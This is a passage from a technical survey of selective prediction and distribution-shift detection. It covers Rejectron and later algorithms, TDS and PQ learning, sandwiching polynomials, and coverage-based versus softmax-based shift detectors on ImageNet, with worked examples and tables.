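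For some classes of functions, rejecting inputs by their distance from the training data approximates rejecting them where consistent classifiers disagree. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses a version space of Lipschitz functions, whose values can change only at a limited rate with distance. If a function must be at least 1 at one training input and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it must be positive at every input less than 2 units away, so all consistent functions agree there. Farther away, some consistent functions are positive and others negative, unless other training inputs determine the sign.

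Rejecting where classifiers disagree can also catch inputs that distance in feature space misses. In the earlier example of cats and trucks, the network kept only the property u, so a dog with u = 1 and v = 5 had the same feature value as a cat. If C contains all linear classifiers of u and v, then "cat if u > 0" and "cat if u − v > 0" agree on every cat and truck, where v is 0, but disagree on the dog. Rejectron would then reject dogs if they made up more than a share ε of the test inputs. It would accept them if every classifier in C used only u. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because neither label is correct for a dog.

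### Later algorithms

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's example what action to take in each state. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states in the test environment, where actions have different effects. For instance, dashcam footage from a new city shows how experts drive but not how they move the steering wheel.

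The SeqRejectron algorithm follows one policy that fits the training data and compares it with a small set of other consistent policies, called validators. It stops at the first state in which any validator would choose a different action. Applying Rejectron separately to each of H steps would require on the order of H² times as many recorded runs, even if the total loss over a run stays bounded. SeqRejectron avoids the H² factor by checking the whole run up to the current step.

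The number of validators depends on neither the length of the run nor the number of policies. Suppose we draw 19 validators and a twentieth policy at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the twentieth policy deviates from the chosen policy before any of the validators do in at most 5% of runs. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of choosing validators guarantees this 5% bound for every consistent policy, including the expert's own.

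Rejectron needs an exact ERM procedure, which is difficult to provide for many classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses polynomial regression instead, and *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses disagreement between trained models as a practical test for shift.

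## Rejecting single inputs or the whole test sample

In every round, Rejectron deliberately mislabels the accepted test inputs and runs empirical risk minimization (ERM) on a dataset that includes them. Often no classifier in the class fits all of these labels, so ERM has to find the one with the fewest errors. This is NP-hard even for very simple classes, which means no known algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give the example of disjunctions, classifiers that output 1 if at least one feature from a list is present. A user can train an ordinary network instead of running ERM, but then loses the guarantee.

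### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade return to Chow's losses, in which an abstention costs c. Their algorithm takes n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, and trains a classifier h that fits the training labels. It then gives each test input x_i a probability a_i of abstaining. If f* is the correct labelling, the loss on the test sample is

(1/n) · Σ_i [c · a_i + (1 − a_i) · 1{h(x_i) ≠ f*(x_i)}],

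where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since f* is unknown, the algorithm considers every classifier that reproduces the training labels as a possible f*. It picks the abstention probabilities that make the largest of the resulting losses as small as possible.

In the earlier interval example, all 1,000 training inputs have label 0, and the correct labelling may be 1 on an interval inside any one gap between them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test inputs lie in a single gap and the other 700 lie in 140 other gaps, with five in each. Suppose also that h always outputs 0 and c is 0.1.

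| Abstain on | Loss from abstaining | Most errors possible | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no inputs | 0 | 300 | 30% |
| the 300 inputs in one gap | 30 | 5 | 3.5% |
| all 1,000 inputs | 100 | 0 | 10% |

The algorithm's choice is very close to the second row. Abstaining wherever consistent classifiers disagree, as El-Yaniv and Wiener do, gives the third row.

For a class of VC dimension d, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

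c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

To see why, suppose TV(P, Q) is 0.1. The test sample then looks like a sample from P with about 10% of the inputs replaced. Abstaining on only those inputs would add 0.1c to the loss. The remaining inputs come from the training distribution, so every classifier that fits the training labels agrees with h on nearly all of them. This choice therefore has a low loss whichever consistent classifier is correct. The algorithm cannot identify the replaced inputs, but it minimizes the worst-case loss over all possible choices of which inputs to reject, so its worst-case loss is no higher.

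With d = 10, n = 10,000, c = 0.1 and TV(P, Q) = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 1% + 3% = 4%. At the same sample size, Rejectron's theorem guarantees only a rejection rate on P of at most 28.6% and an unrejected error of at most 57.2%. However, the two guarantees limit different quantities, and with c = 0.1, a loss of 4% is compatible with abstaining on 40% of the test inputs. The 4% bound also holds only on average over samples. A bound that holds with high probability needs an extra term on the order of c/√n.

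The bound can be looser than necessary when it uses the total variation distance, which is 0.91 in the mushroom example. A second version counts only the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and multiplies the other term by k. With a million inputs of each kind, d = 10 and c = 0.1, the first version gives 9.1% for the mushrooms and the second gives 1.4% at k = 10.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time for linear regression, but it still needs exact empirical risk minimization for classification. A fixed penalty for abstaining therefore improves the guarantee but doesn't remove the computational problem in classification.

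### Accepting or refusing a whole test sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a coarser kind of abstention, which they call TDS learning. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either refuses the whole test sample or accepts it and returns a classifier h for all inputs from Q. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

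- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, h mislabels at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q.
- **Completeness:** if P = Q, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that always refuses. It applies only when the test distribution Q equals the training distribution P, so the learner may refuse even a small, harmless shift. The learner may also accept a large shift, as long as the classifier h stays accurate.

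The learner cannot check h directly because the test inputs have no labels. The number of samples needed to test whether P and Q are equal can grow exponentially with the number of features, so Klivans and colleagues test only properties of Q that affect the class of classifiers in question.

One method counts the test inputs on which consistent classifiers disagree. In the threshold example, the training labels show only that the correct cut is between 3 and 7. Four of the six test inputs lie in that range, so the learner rejects the whole sample. The same method works in many dimensions for halfspaces, which are classifiers that output 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, if the boundary passes through the origin and the training inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

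The method fails for a halfspace whose boundary is far from the origin, because the training sample may contain no input with label 1, and the learner then can't infer the boundary's direction. The learner instead compares moments, which are averages of products of features. Suppose the correct label is 1 only beyond 4 standard deviations in some unknown direction, and let z be a test input's coordinate in that direction. The average of z⁴ is 3 under a standard Gaussian distribution. If the test sample has the same average in every direction, at most 3/4⁴, or 1.2%, of the test inputs can lie beyond 4. A classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong only on those inputs, so this bound on its error holds whatever else is true of Q.

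Some classes are much harder to learn under shift than without it. One example is monotone functions of d on-off features, where switching a feature on can change the label from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Suppose the training inputs are uniformly random and all have label 0, while the test inputs come from a hidden list of 2^(0.1d) random inputs. The correct label is 1 for every input on the list and for any input obtained from one by switching features on. A random training input can be obtained this way from a given listed input with probability only (3/4)^d, so almost certainly no training input has label 1. The test sample is also too small to contain repeats that would reveal the list. The learner therefore cannot distinguish these data from data without shift in which every label is 0. It must accept the test sample in that case, so it also accepts here, and its classifier is wrong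 on almost every test input.

Klivans and colleagues conclude that any TDS learner for this class needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test inputs when the number of features, d, is large. For 1,000 features, that is about a trillion inputs.

### From rejected inputs to a refused sample

A PQ learner, which limits both the rejection rate on P and the unrejected error on Q, can also decide whether to refuse a whole sample. The procedure has three steps, shown here for ε = 12%:

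1. Run the PQ learner with a limit of ε/4, or 3%, on each rate. It returns a classifier h and a selector.
2. Measure how many fresh inputs from Q the selector rejects. This needs no labels, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already pointed out.
3. If the measured rate is above ε/3, or 4%, refuse the sample. Otherwise accept it and use h for all inputs, including those the selector would reject.

With about 15,000 fresh inputs, the measured rate has at most a 5% chance of being more than one percentage point too high, and at most a 5% chance of being more than one percentage point too low.

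The selector rejects at most 3% of P, so if P = Q, it also rejects at most 3% of Q. The measured rejection rate should then be at most 4%, so the learner accepts, as completeness requires.

If the learner accepts a sample from any Q, the selector's measured rejection rate is at most 4%, and its true rejection rate should be at most 5%. In the worst case, h mislabels every input the selector would have rejected, as well as at most 3% of Q among the inputs the selector accepts. The total error is at most 8%, which is below 12%, so the learner is sound.

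Converting a selector into a TDS learner discards the information about which inputs were rejected. If the selector rejects the new mushroom species, which makes up 10% of the test inputs, its user still gets labels for the other 90%. The TDS learner built from it rejects the whole sample, because 10% is above the limit on rejected inputs.

### From refused samples to rejected inputs

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a preprint from May 2026, proves that the opposite conversion is possible, even though a TDS learner's refusal does not show which inputs caused it. Given a TDS learner that works for every training distribution, the paper constructs a PQ learner for the same class. Both rates of the PQ learner are at most a constant times ε, and its running time is polynomially related to that of the TDS learner.

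The construction first turns a refusal into a very weak test of single inputs. Suppose a TDS learner uses 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of samples from P but only 49% of samples from Q. Take a sample from P and replace its inputs one at a time with inputs from Q. The probability of acceptance falls by 50 percentage points over the 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. If the other 999 inputs are fixed at suitable values, the learner's decision depends on the one input that varies, and it accepts slightly more often when that input comes from P.

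The PQ learner combines many of these weak tests in a branching program, which sends each input along a path of decision points. At each point, the PQ learner runs the TDS learner again on only the training and test inputs that reach it. If the TDS learner usually accepts them, the path ends and its classifier labels all inputs there. If not, a new weak test sends the inputs onwards. A path also ends when nearly all inputs on it come from one distribution. The selector rejects inputs on a path that training inputs hardly ever take, which adds little to the rejection rate on P. It accepts inputs on a path that test inputs hardly ever take, since even wrong labels there add little to the error on Q.

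The TDS learner has to work for every training distribution because each decision point receives only part of the original training data. Part of a Gaussian distribution is not Gaussian, so the construction cannot convert a learner that works only for Gaussian inputs. It is enough, however, for the learner to work for distributions with properties that still hold when inputs are removed, such as a minimum distance between the inputs and the class boundary. The proof also assumes that one classifier from the class correctly labels both P and Q.

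This conversion is useful for theory but impractical. The number of levels in the branching program grows with the square of the sample size, so a learner that uses 1,000 inputs leads to a program with roughly a million levels, ignoring constant factors. The selector must also rerun the TDS learner for each new input.

Refusing whole test samples is, in general, no easier than rejecting single inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* replaced Rejectron's ERM procedure with a weaker one called a reliable learner, which handles label noise in only one direction, and showed that PQ learning, which rejects single inputs, is exactly as hard as reliable learning. A later result shows that TDS learning, which refuses whole samples, is equally hard when the training distribution is arbitrary. TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as ordinary learning of regions bounded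 by about 1/ε flat boundaries. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for learning such regions, even those with only two boundaries.

### Labels for chosen points

Learning halfspaces becomes much easier if the learner can make membership queries, which means choosing any point and asking for its correct label. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that uses membership queries. It works for any P and Q and makes all its queries before it sees the test inputs.

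Suppose the boundary passes through the origin and w is the unit vector perpendicular to it. The learner requests labels for random points from a Gaussian distribution, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. With suitable scaling, this average is an estimate v of w. If every input x has length 1 and v is within γ/3 of w, then v · x and w · x differ by at most γ/3. The selector accepts x if v · x is at least 2γ/3 or at most −2γ/3, because v · x then has the same sign as w · x and the predicted label must be correct.

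If many training inputs lie too close to the boundary for this test, the learner transforms the space so that a reasonable share of them are farther away, labels those, and repeats this on the rest until at most a fraction ε/2 remains.

This selector needs no test inputs, and, with high probability over the learner's random choices, every label it accepts is correct. But the queried labels are hard to get, because a random point in the space of pixel values is an image of noise, which nobody can label as a cat or a truck. With the constants in the proof, the learner would also need about 1.3 billion labels in each round for 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

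### Faster selectors for known input distributions

The efficient algorithms that don't use queries rely on assumptions about the training inputs, but not about how the test inputs are distributed. In the rest of this section, d is the number of features.

Goel, Shetty and colleagues gave the first PQ learners of this kind in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024). No earlier PQ learner for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs had a running time better than exponential in some power of d. Theirs takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

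Goel, Shetty and colleagues also made TDS learners less sensitive to small shifts. Suppose one test input in 1,000 has the value 10 in some direction and the rest follow the training distribution P. The average of z⁴ then rises from 3 to 13, and a learner that compares moments rejects the whole sample because of 0.1% of its inputs. Their learner instead looks for a polynomial whose average square is much higher on the test sample than under P, and rejects only the inputs where that square is very large. In this example it can reject inputs with z² > 25 and accept the other 99.9% of the test sample. Fewer than one in a million inputs from P would be rejected by this rule.

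This procedure is related to the distance scores used with neural networks. Among polynomials of degree 1 whose average square under P is 1, the largest squared value at an input x is 1 plus the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of P. Higher degrees give more complex measures of distance. Unlike an ordinary distance threshold, the algorithm rejects inputs in a region only if that region is also much more common in the test sample than in P.

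The table compares running times for rejecting single inputs with those for a TDS learner that tolerates small shifts. Õ omits logarithmic factors.

| Class | Training inputs | Rejecting single inputs | Refusing the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, no label noise | Gaussian | d^(O(log 1/ε)) | d^(O(log 1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces, label noise | Gaussian or uniform on-off features | d^(Õ(1/ε⁴)) | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) |
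| Decision trees of size s, label noise | Uniform on-off features | d^(O(log(s/ε))) | d^(O(log(s/ε))) |

Label noise greatly increases the running time needed to achieve the guarantee for halfspaces. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent in the running time is 10,000 for rejecting single inputs and 100 for rejecting the whole test sample.

### Sandwiching polynomials

These algorithms work for classes whose members lie between two simple polynomials. Polynomials p_down and p_up sandwich a classifier f if p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x. The sandwich is useful if the average gap between them under P is small.

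For example, suppose ten features are each 1 when on and 0 when off, and f is 1 only if all ten are on. Then f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀, a polynomial of degree 10. A sandwich needs only degree 7, with p_down = 0 and p_up = x₁ · … · x₇. These bounds differ only when the first seven features are all on, so the average gap is 1/128, or about 0.8%, if the features are independent and equally likely to be on or off. The same sandwich would work if f had 1,000 features.

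Goel, Shetty and colleagues required the average squared gap between the two polynomials to be small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, a preprint from May 2026, requires only the average gap to be small. If the gap is 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, its average is 0.1 but the average of its square is 1. The older condition therefore excludes polynomials that are far apart on a few inputs.

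The sandwich makes it possible to bound errors without knowing the correct labelling. If h is the trained classifier and f* the correct one, an error occurs where h = 1 and f* = 0, or where h = 0 and f* = 1. In both cases the sandwich gives

error ≤ h · (1 − p_down) + (1 − h) · p_up.

If the averages of both terms over the accepted test inputs are at most R times their averages under P, then, without label noise, the unrejected error on Q is at most about R times the error rate of h on P. The two polynomials are unknown, so the algorithm enforces this condition for all polynomials of low degree. Each time it finds a violation, it finds and rejects a region whose share of the test sample is more than R times its share of P. The rejected regions' shares of the test sample add up to at most 1, so together these regions contain at most about 1/R of P.

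In the example with ten features, suppose h always outputs 0. It is wrong on only one in 1,024 inputs from P, but an adversary fills 30% of the test sample with copies of the input that has all ten features on. The average of (1 − h) · p_up is 0.8% under P and 31% on the test sample, which is a clear violation for R = 10. Rejecting every input whose first seven features are on removes all the errors but also rejects 0.8% of P.

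The preprint compares the running times of its algorithms with the best earlier ones for constant error and rejection rates under pure covariate shift. In the table, a polynomial threshold function outputs 1 where a polynomial is positive, so a halfspace is a polynomial threshold function of degree 1. A DNF formula has several lists of conditions and outputs 1 if every condition in at least one list holds. Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian and many others with a single peak.

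| Class | Training inputs | New running time | Earlier running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial thresholds of degree 2 | Uniform on-off features | poly(d) | 2^(O(d)) |
| Polynomial thresholds of constant degree | Gaussian | poly(d) | 2^(poly(d)) |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave | poly(d) | none |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform on-off features | d^(O(log² s)) | d^(Õ(√s)) |

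For DNF formulas, the new bound improves on the old one only when the size s is large. If we ignore the hidden factors and use natural logarithms, the exponent for s = 1,000 is 48 in the new bound and 32 in the old one. For s = 1,000,000, it is 191 in the new bound and 1,000 in the old one.

The guarantee under label noise also improves. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 2% under both P and Q, the theorem allows a rejection rate of 20% on P with an unrejected error of at most about 22%. For the same noise rate, Rejectron's theorem gives a rejection rate of 80% and an unrejected error of 44%, but it covers arbitrary training distributions and every class of finite VC dimension.

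### Applying these results to images

None of these algorithms yet gives a useful guarantee for a neural network that classifies images. The fast ones need training inputs with a known, well-behaved distribution, but Sun and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that image features are normally distributed within each class. Klivans and colleagues mention that a learner can also test the training inputs and refuse if they do not fit the assumed distribution, but with image features it might refuse every time.

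The correct labelling must also belong to a simple class, or at least be close to a member of it. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, but the results for halfspaces apply to its input features only if those features determine the correct label. They may not, because a network can discard differences that matter, as in the example of cats and dogs.

Running time is another obstacle. For 512 features and ε = 0.05, the bound for halfspaces without label noise is about 130 million steps if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, and about 2 × 10²⁴ if it is 3. The actual running time could be much lower. These papers contain proofs and no large experiments, so they also don't show how many ordinary images the selectors would reject. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* lists as an open question whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

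## Detecting shift from a change in the acceptance rate

A user can turn a PQ learner into a test for whole samples by refusing a sample if the selector rejects too many fresh inputs. The user can run a similar check on an ordinary network. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) sets a confidence threshold that accepts a known share of familiar inputs, then counts how many recent inputs pass it, which requires no labels. If the distribution hasn't changed, about the same share should pass, so a clear drop is a sign of shift.

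Unlike a PQ learner, a confidence threshold doesn't limit the errors on Q. A change in its acceptance rate can be a sign that the inputs have changed, but the predictions may be wrong even if the rate stays steady.

### Guaranteed coverage

The method starts with m unlabelled inputs from P that played no part in training. The network gives each one a confidence score, for which Bar-Shalom and colleagues use 1 minus the entropy of the softmax output. Suppose a fixed threshold accepts k of the m inputs. If the true coverage is b, the number of accepted inputs follows a binomial distribution with success probability b. The lower bound on coverage is the value of b at which k or more acceptances would be a surprise of size δ:

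Σ_{j=k}^{m} C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

The true coverage is below this solution with probability at most δ. The bound mirrors the one on selective risk, with acceptances in place of errors. For example, if a threshold accepts 830 of 1,000 inputs, the true coverage is at least about 80%, with 99% confidence. The formula in the paper starts the sum at k + 1, which makes the bound too high by about 1/m.

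The algorithm finds a threshold for a target coverage with the same binary search as SGR, the method for guaranteed risk. At each step, it accepts more inputs if the bound is at or below the target, and fewer otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, the search takes 10 steps, so each bound uses δ/10, and the threshold must accept about 839 inputs instead of 830 to guarantee 80% coverage. With the 49,000 images in the paper's experiments, it must accept about 80.6%.

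If no two scores are equal, the user can calculate the right k directly instead of searching for it, because the true coverage of a threshold at the k-th highest score follows a beta distribution that depends only on k and m. In the example, this gives k = 830. The direct calculation also avoids a weakness shared by the proofs for the search and for SGR.

### From a window of inputs to an alarm

Suppose a threshold has a guaranteed coverage of 80%, and the system accepts only 62 of the last 100 inputs. Without shift, the expected number is at least 80, with a standard deviation of about 4. The probability of 62 or fewer acceptances is at most

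Σ_{j=0}^{62} C(100, j) · 0.8^j · 0.2^(100−j) ≈ 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. A user who checks 100 separate windows a day would see such a low count about once in 400 days by chance. An alarm at the usual 5% level would go off about five times a day without any shift.

Detecting a small drop in the acceptance rate requires a larger window of inputs. Suppose a classifier normally accepts 80% of inputs. With a window of 100 inputs, an alarm set to trigger at 72 or fewer acceptances has a false alarm rate of 3.4%, but it detects a drop to 75% in only 28% of windows. With 1,000 inputs and a similar false alarm rate, an alarm detects the same drop about 98% of the time.

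One threshold can also miss a shift that another would reveal. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images outside the ImageNet classes, the acceptance rate was still above the bound at a coverage of 90%. The largest shortfall was at a coverage of about 40%. Their method, coverage-based detection, therefore uses ten thresholds with target coverages spread between 10% and 100%, and averages the shortfalls:

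V = (1/10) · Σ_j max(b_j − ĉ_j, 0)

Here b_j is the guaranteed coverage at threshold j, and ĉ_j is the share of the window that passes this threshold. If b_j is 40%, 80% and 90% at three thresholds, and ĉ_j is 25%, 62% and 91%, the shortfalls are 15, 18 and 0 percentage points. The surplus at the third threshold doesn't reduce the total.

A t-test, which compares an average with its estimated standard error, determines whether V is large enough for an alarm. With a window of 100 inputs and ten thresholds, the test uses 1,000 values, one for each pair of input and threshold.

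This last step is the weakest part of the method. Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect V to be zero when there is no shift, but their guarantee applies only to the true coverage, not to the acceptance rate in a small window. A threshold with a true coverage of 80.6% accepts 80 or fewer of 100 inputs almost half the time. The t-test also treats the ten values for one input as independent, but they are correlated because an input that passes a strict threshold passes every looser one. When all ten thresholds show a shortfall, the true standard error is about 2.4 times what the test assumes. By a normal approximation, a test at a nominal 5% level would raise a false alarm in roughly 20% or more of unshifted 100-input windows. A user can avoid this by computing V for many windows of held-out familiar data and setting the alarm at the value of V that only 5% of those windows exceed.

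### Comparing the network's outputs before and after

The main alternative compares all of the network's outputs on old and new inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced this method as black box shift detection. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. The share of positive predictions stays near 0.1% for months, then rises to 5% in January. Because the classifier is the same, the rise must come from a change in the X-rays.

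Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. This differs from covariate shift because the probability of a label for a given input changes. During an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia.

Under label shift, predicted labels can show how common each class has become. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of the others. If a share q of patients have pneumonia, the share of positive predictions is 0.9q + 0.02(1 − q), or 0.02 + 0.88q. A rise from 2.9% to 10.8% then means that q has risen from 1% to 10%. If the classifier flagged both groups equally often, the share of positive predictions would not depend on q. With more classes, Lipton and colleagues require an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier predicts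 each label for each true class. They prove that the predicted shares then change if and only if the true shares do, as long as the training data include every class in the test data. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) builds on the same equation to estimate class shares.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) tested the approach on other kinds of shift, using the softmax probabilities as well as the predicted labels. For each class, they compare the probabilities on old and new inputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This gives one p-value for each of the K classes, and they report a shift if the smallest is below 0.05/K.

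The next table shows how often different methods detected artificial shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. One method, the domain classifier, is a separate network that learns to tell old images from new ones.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
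| Predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The softmax probabilities worked best, even though most of these shifts were not label shifts. Shifts were much harder to detect when they affected fewer of the images. When a shift affected 10% of the images, the softmax test detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. When it affected all of them, the rates were 64% and 84%.

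### Results on ImageNet

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the methods on three ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, the small MobileNetV3-S, and ViT-T, a small vision transformer. They used 49,000 validation images to set the thresholds and the other 1,000 for the test windows, and repeated this with 15 random splits. The shifts included adversarial changes, noise, rotation, zooming out, ImageNet-O, and ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

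The table gives the AUROC for separating shifted windows from unshifted ones, averaged over the shifts. The mean-entropy test uses the same confidence score as coverage-based detection but compares only the average score.

| Network | Method | 10 inputs | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Coverage-based detection | 78% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Softmax comparison | 61% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
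| ResNet-50 | Mean entropy | 64% | 74% | 80% | 90% |
| MobileNetV3-S | Coverage-based detection | 80% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3-S | Softmax comparison | 71% | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| MobileNetV3-S | Mean entropy | 52% | 85% | 87% | 98% |
| ViT-T | Coverage-based detection | 89% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| ViT-T | Softmax comparison | 62% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| ViT-T | Mean entropy | 69% | 75% | 89% | 97% |

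Coverage-based detection has the clearest advantage when windows are small. One likely reason is that the softmax comparison runs 1,000 tests on ImageNet, one per class, so a single test must reach a p-value below 0.00005. With windows of 1,000 inputs, the two methods perform about equally well. The AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the windows, so the t-test's false alarms don't affect these results. With only 15 splits, differences of one or two points mean little.

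A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many shifts. When the alarm level was set to allow false alarms in 5% of unshifted windows, coverage-based detection on the ResNet-50 missed 84% of shifted windows of 10 inputs, compared with 67% for the softmax comparison. With windows of 50 inputs, coverage-based detection missed 17% and the softmax comparison missed 27%.

The best method also depends on the shift. With windows of 200 images, the softmax comparison had an AUROC of 91% on slightly zoomed-out images, compared with 76% for coverage-based detection. On a weak adversarial attack, coverage-based detection did better, with 99% compared with 80%. On ImageNet-O, which contains images from new classes, the best test for windows of 10 compared the network's feature vectors, using distances between pairs of images. It reached 96%, while coverage-based detection reached 61%. The images from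 new classes evidently differed more in their features than in the network's confidence.

Coverage-based detection is also much faster. With a million reference inputs and a window of 10, it took 0.0005 seconds, while the softmax comparison took 97 seconds. The coverage-based method stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds, whereas the softmax comparison stores a billion probabilities, 1,000 for each reference input. Part of the speed difference is avoidable, because the softmax comparison sorted the reference values again for every window. Sorting them once would leave only a few hundred comparisons per class, but would not reduce memory use.

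### Shifts that raise no alarm

The acceptance rate can stay constant while the error rate rises. Suppose the selector in the earlier two-hospital example accepts 85% of clear scans and 85% of grainy ones. The acceptance rate is then the same at both hospitals, but the selective risk is much higher at the second.

The same problem arises when foreign inputs produce the same scores as familiar ones, as the dogs did in the network trained only to separate cats from trucks. Comparing all the softmax outputs doesn't help if those are identical too. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is trying to deceive the system. The dogs suggest this is too optimistic, since nobody designed those images to deceive the network.

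Some shifts make the network more confident and so raise coverage. In the bell-curve example, the confidence rule accepts 48% of familiar readings. If a faulty sensor sends the value 10 in a fifth of cases, the rule accepts all of those, and coverage rises to 58%. An adversary can also raise coverage by repeatedly submitting an input that the network misclassifies and the rule accepts. The main version of coverage-based detection tests only for drops in coverage, so it misses both changes.

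In an appendix, Bar-Shalom and colleagues add upper bounds on coverage and also count surpluses. They left these out of the main method because no shift in their experiments made the networks overconfident. With the upper bounds, the alarm can detect the faulty sensor, but it will also go off if the inputs become easier to classify.

Rises and falls in the acceptance rate for different inputs can also cancel out. Suppose a selector normally accepts 80% of images from several cameras. One camera freezes on a clear image, which now makes up 20% of the inputs and always passes. Fog lowers the acceptance rate for the other images to 75%. The overall rate is still 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. Measuring the acceptance rate at several thresholds makes a missed shift less likely, because the changes would have to cancel at every threshold.

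A change in class shares can go undetected for a similar reason. If dogs replace cats in the inputs and the network is equally confident about both, the acceptance rate stays the same at every threshold. Black box shift detection would find this change from the predicted labels.

### Alarms about harmless shifts

The alarm can also go off when the selector is working well. Suppose a selector accepts all clear scans, with an error rate of 1%, and rejects all blurred ones. If the share of blurred scans rises from 20% to 38%, the acceptance rate falls from 80% to 62% and the alarm goes off. The hospital may want to repair its scanner, but the selective risk is still 1%, so the predictions it receives are as reliable as before.

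In the ImageNet experiments, slightly zooming out lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy only from 80.4% to 78.6%. With windows of 1,000 images, coverage-based detection still separated shifted windows from unshifted ones with an AUROC of 100%. Large windows make very small changes detectable, so a low p-value does not mean that a shift is serious.

Comparing softmax outputs has the same limitation. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their test detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The test even detected a harmless shift between the original training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes slant slightly differently. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* describes failing to separate harmful from harmless shifts as a general limitation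 of traditional methods. The tests in the next section are designed to overcome it.

### Inputs that arrive in correlated order

The binomial calculation assumes that every input in the window is an independent draw from P. Consecutive inputs in a real stream often resemble each other, as the frames of a video do. Suppose a window of 100 frames consists of ten scenes of ten almost identical frames each, and the selector accepts or rejects all frames of a scene together. It then accepts 62 or fewer frames whenever it accepts six or fewer scenes. At 80% coverage, the probability of this is 12%, compared with one in 40,000 for independent frames.

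Weaker correlation also increases the variance of the number of acceptances. If inputs come in groups of r and the accept-or-reject decisions within each group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (r − 1)ρ. For r = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so the standard deviation rises from 4 to 7.7. The probability of 62 or fewer acceptances is then about 1%.

A window can also cover too short a period to represent P. Suppose a driving system accepts 86% of daytime images and 62% of night images, and a quarter of all images are taken at night. The overall coverage is 0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 62% = 80%. A window of 100 night images contains about 62 acceptances, so the alarm goes off every night although nothing unusual has happened. Longer windows and random sampling over several days would help but would delay detection of a real shift. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff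 for estimates of class shares, which become more precise but less current as the window grows.

Rabanser and colleagues left open the problem of detecting shift in correlated streams. Bar-Shalom and colleagues present their method as a monitor for a stream of inputs, but they built their windows from randomly selected images, so their experiments don't show how often the method would raise false alarms on a real stream. A user can estimate this rate by running the detector on streams recorded during normal operation, with the inputs in their original order.

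## Detectron: testing for harmful shift with trained disagreement

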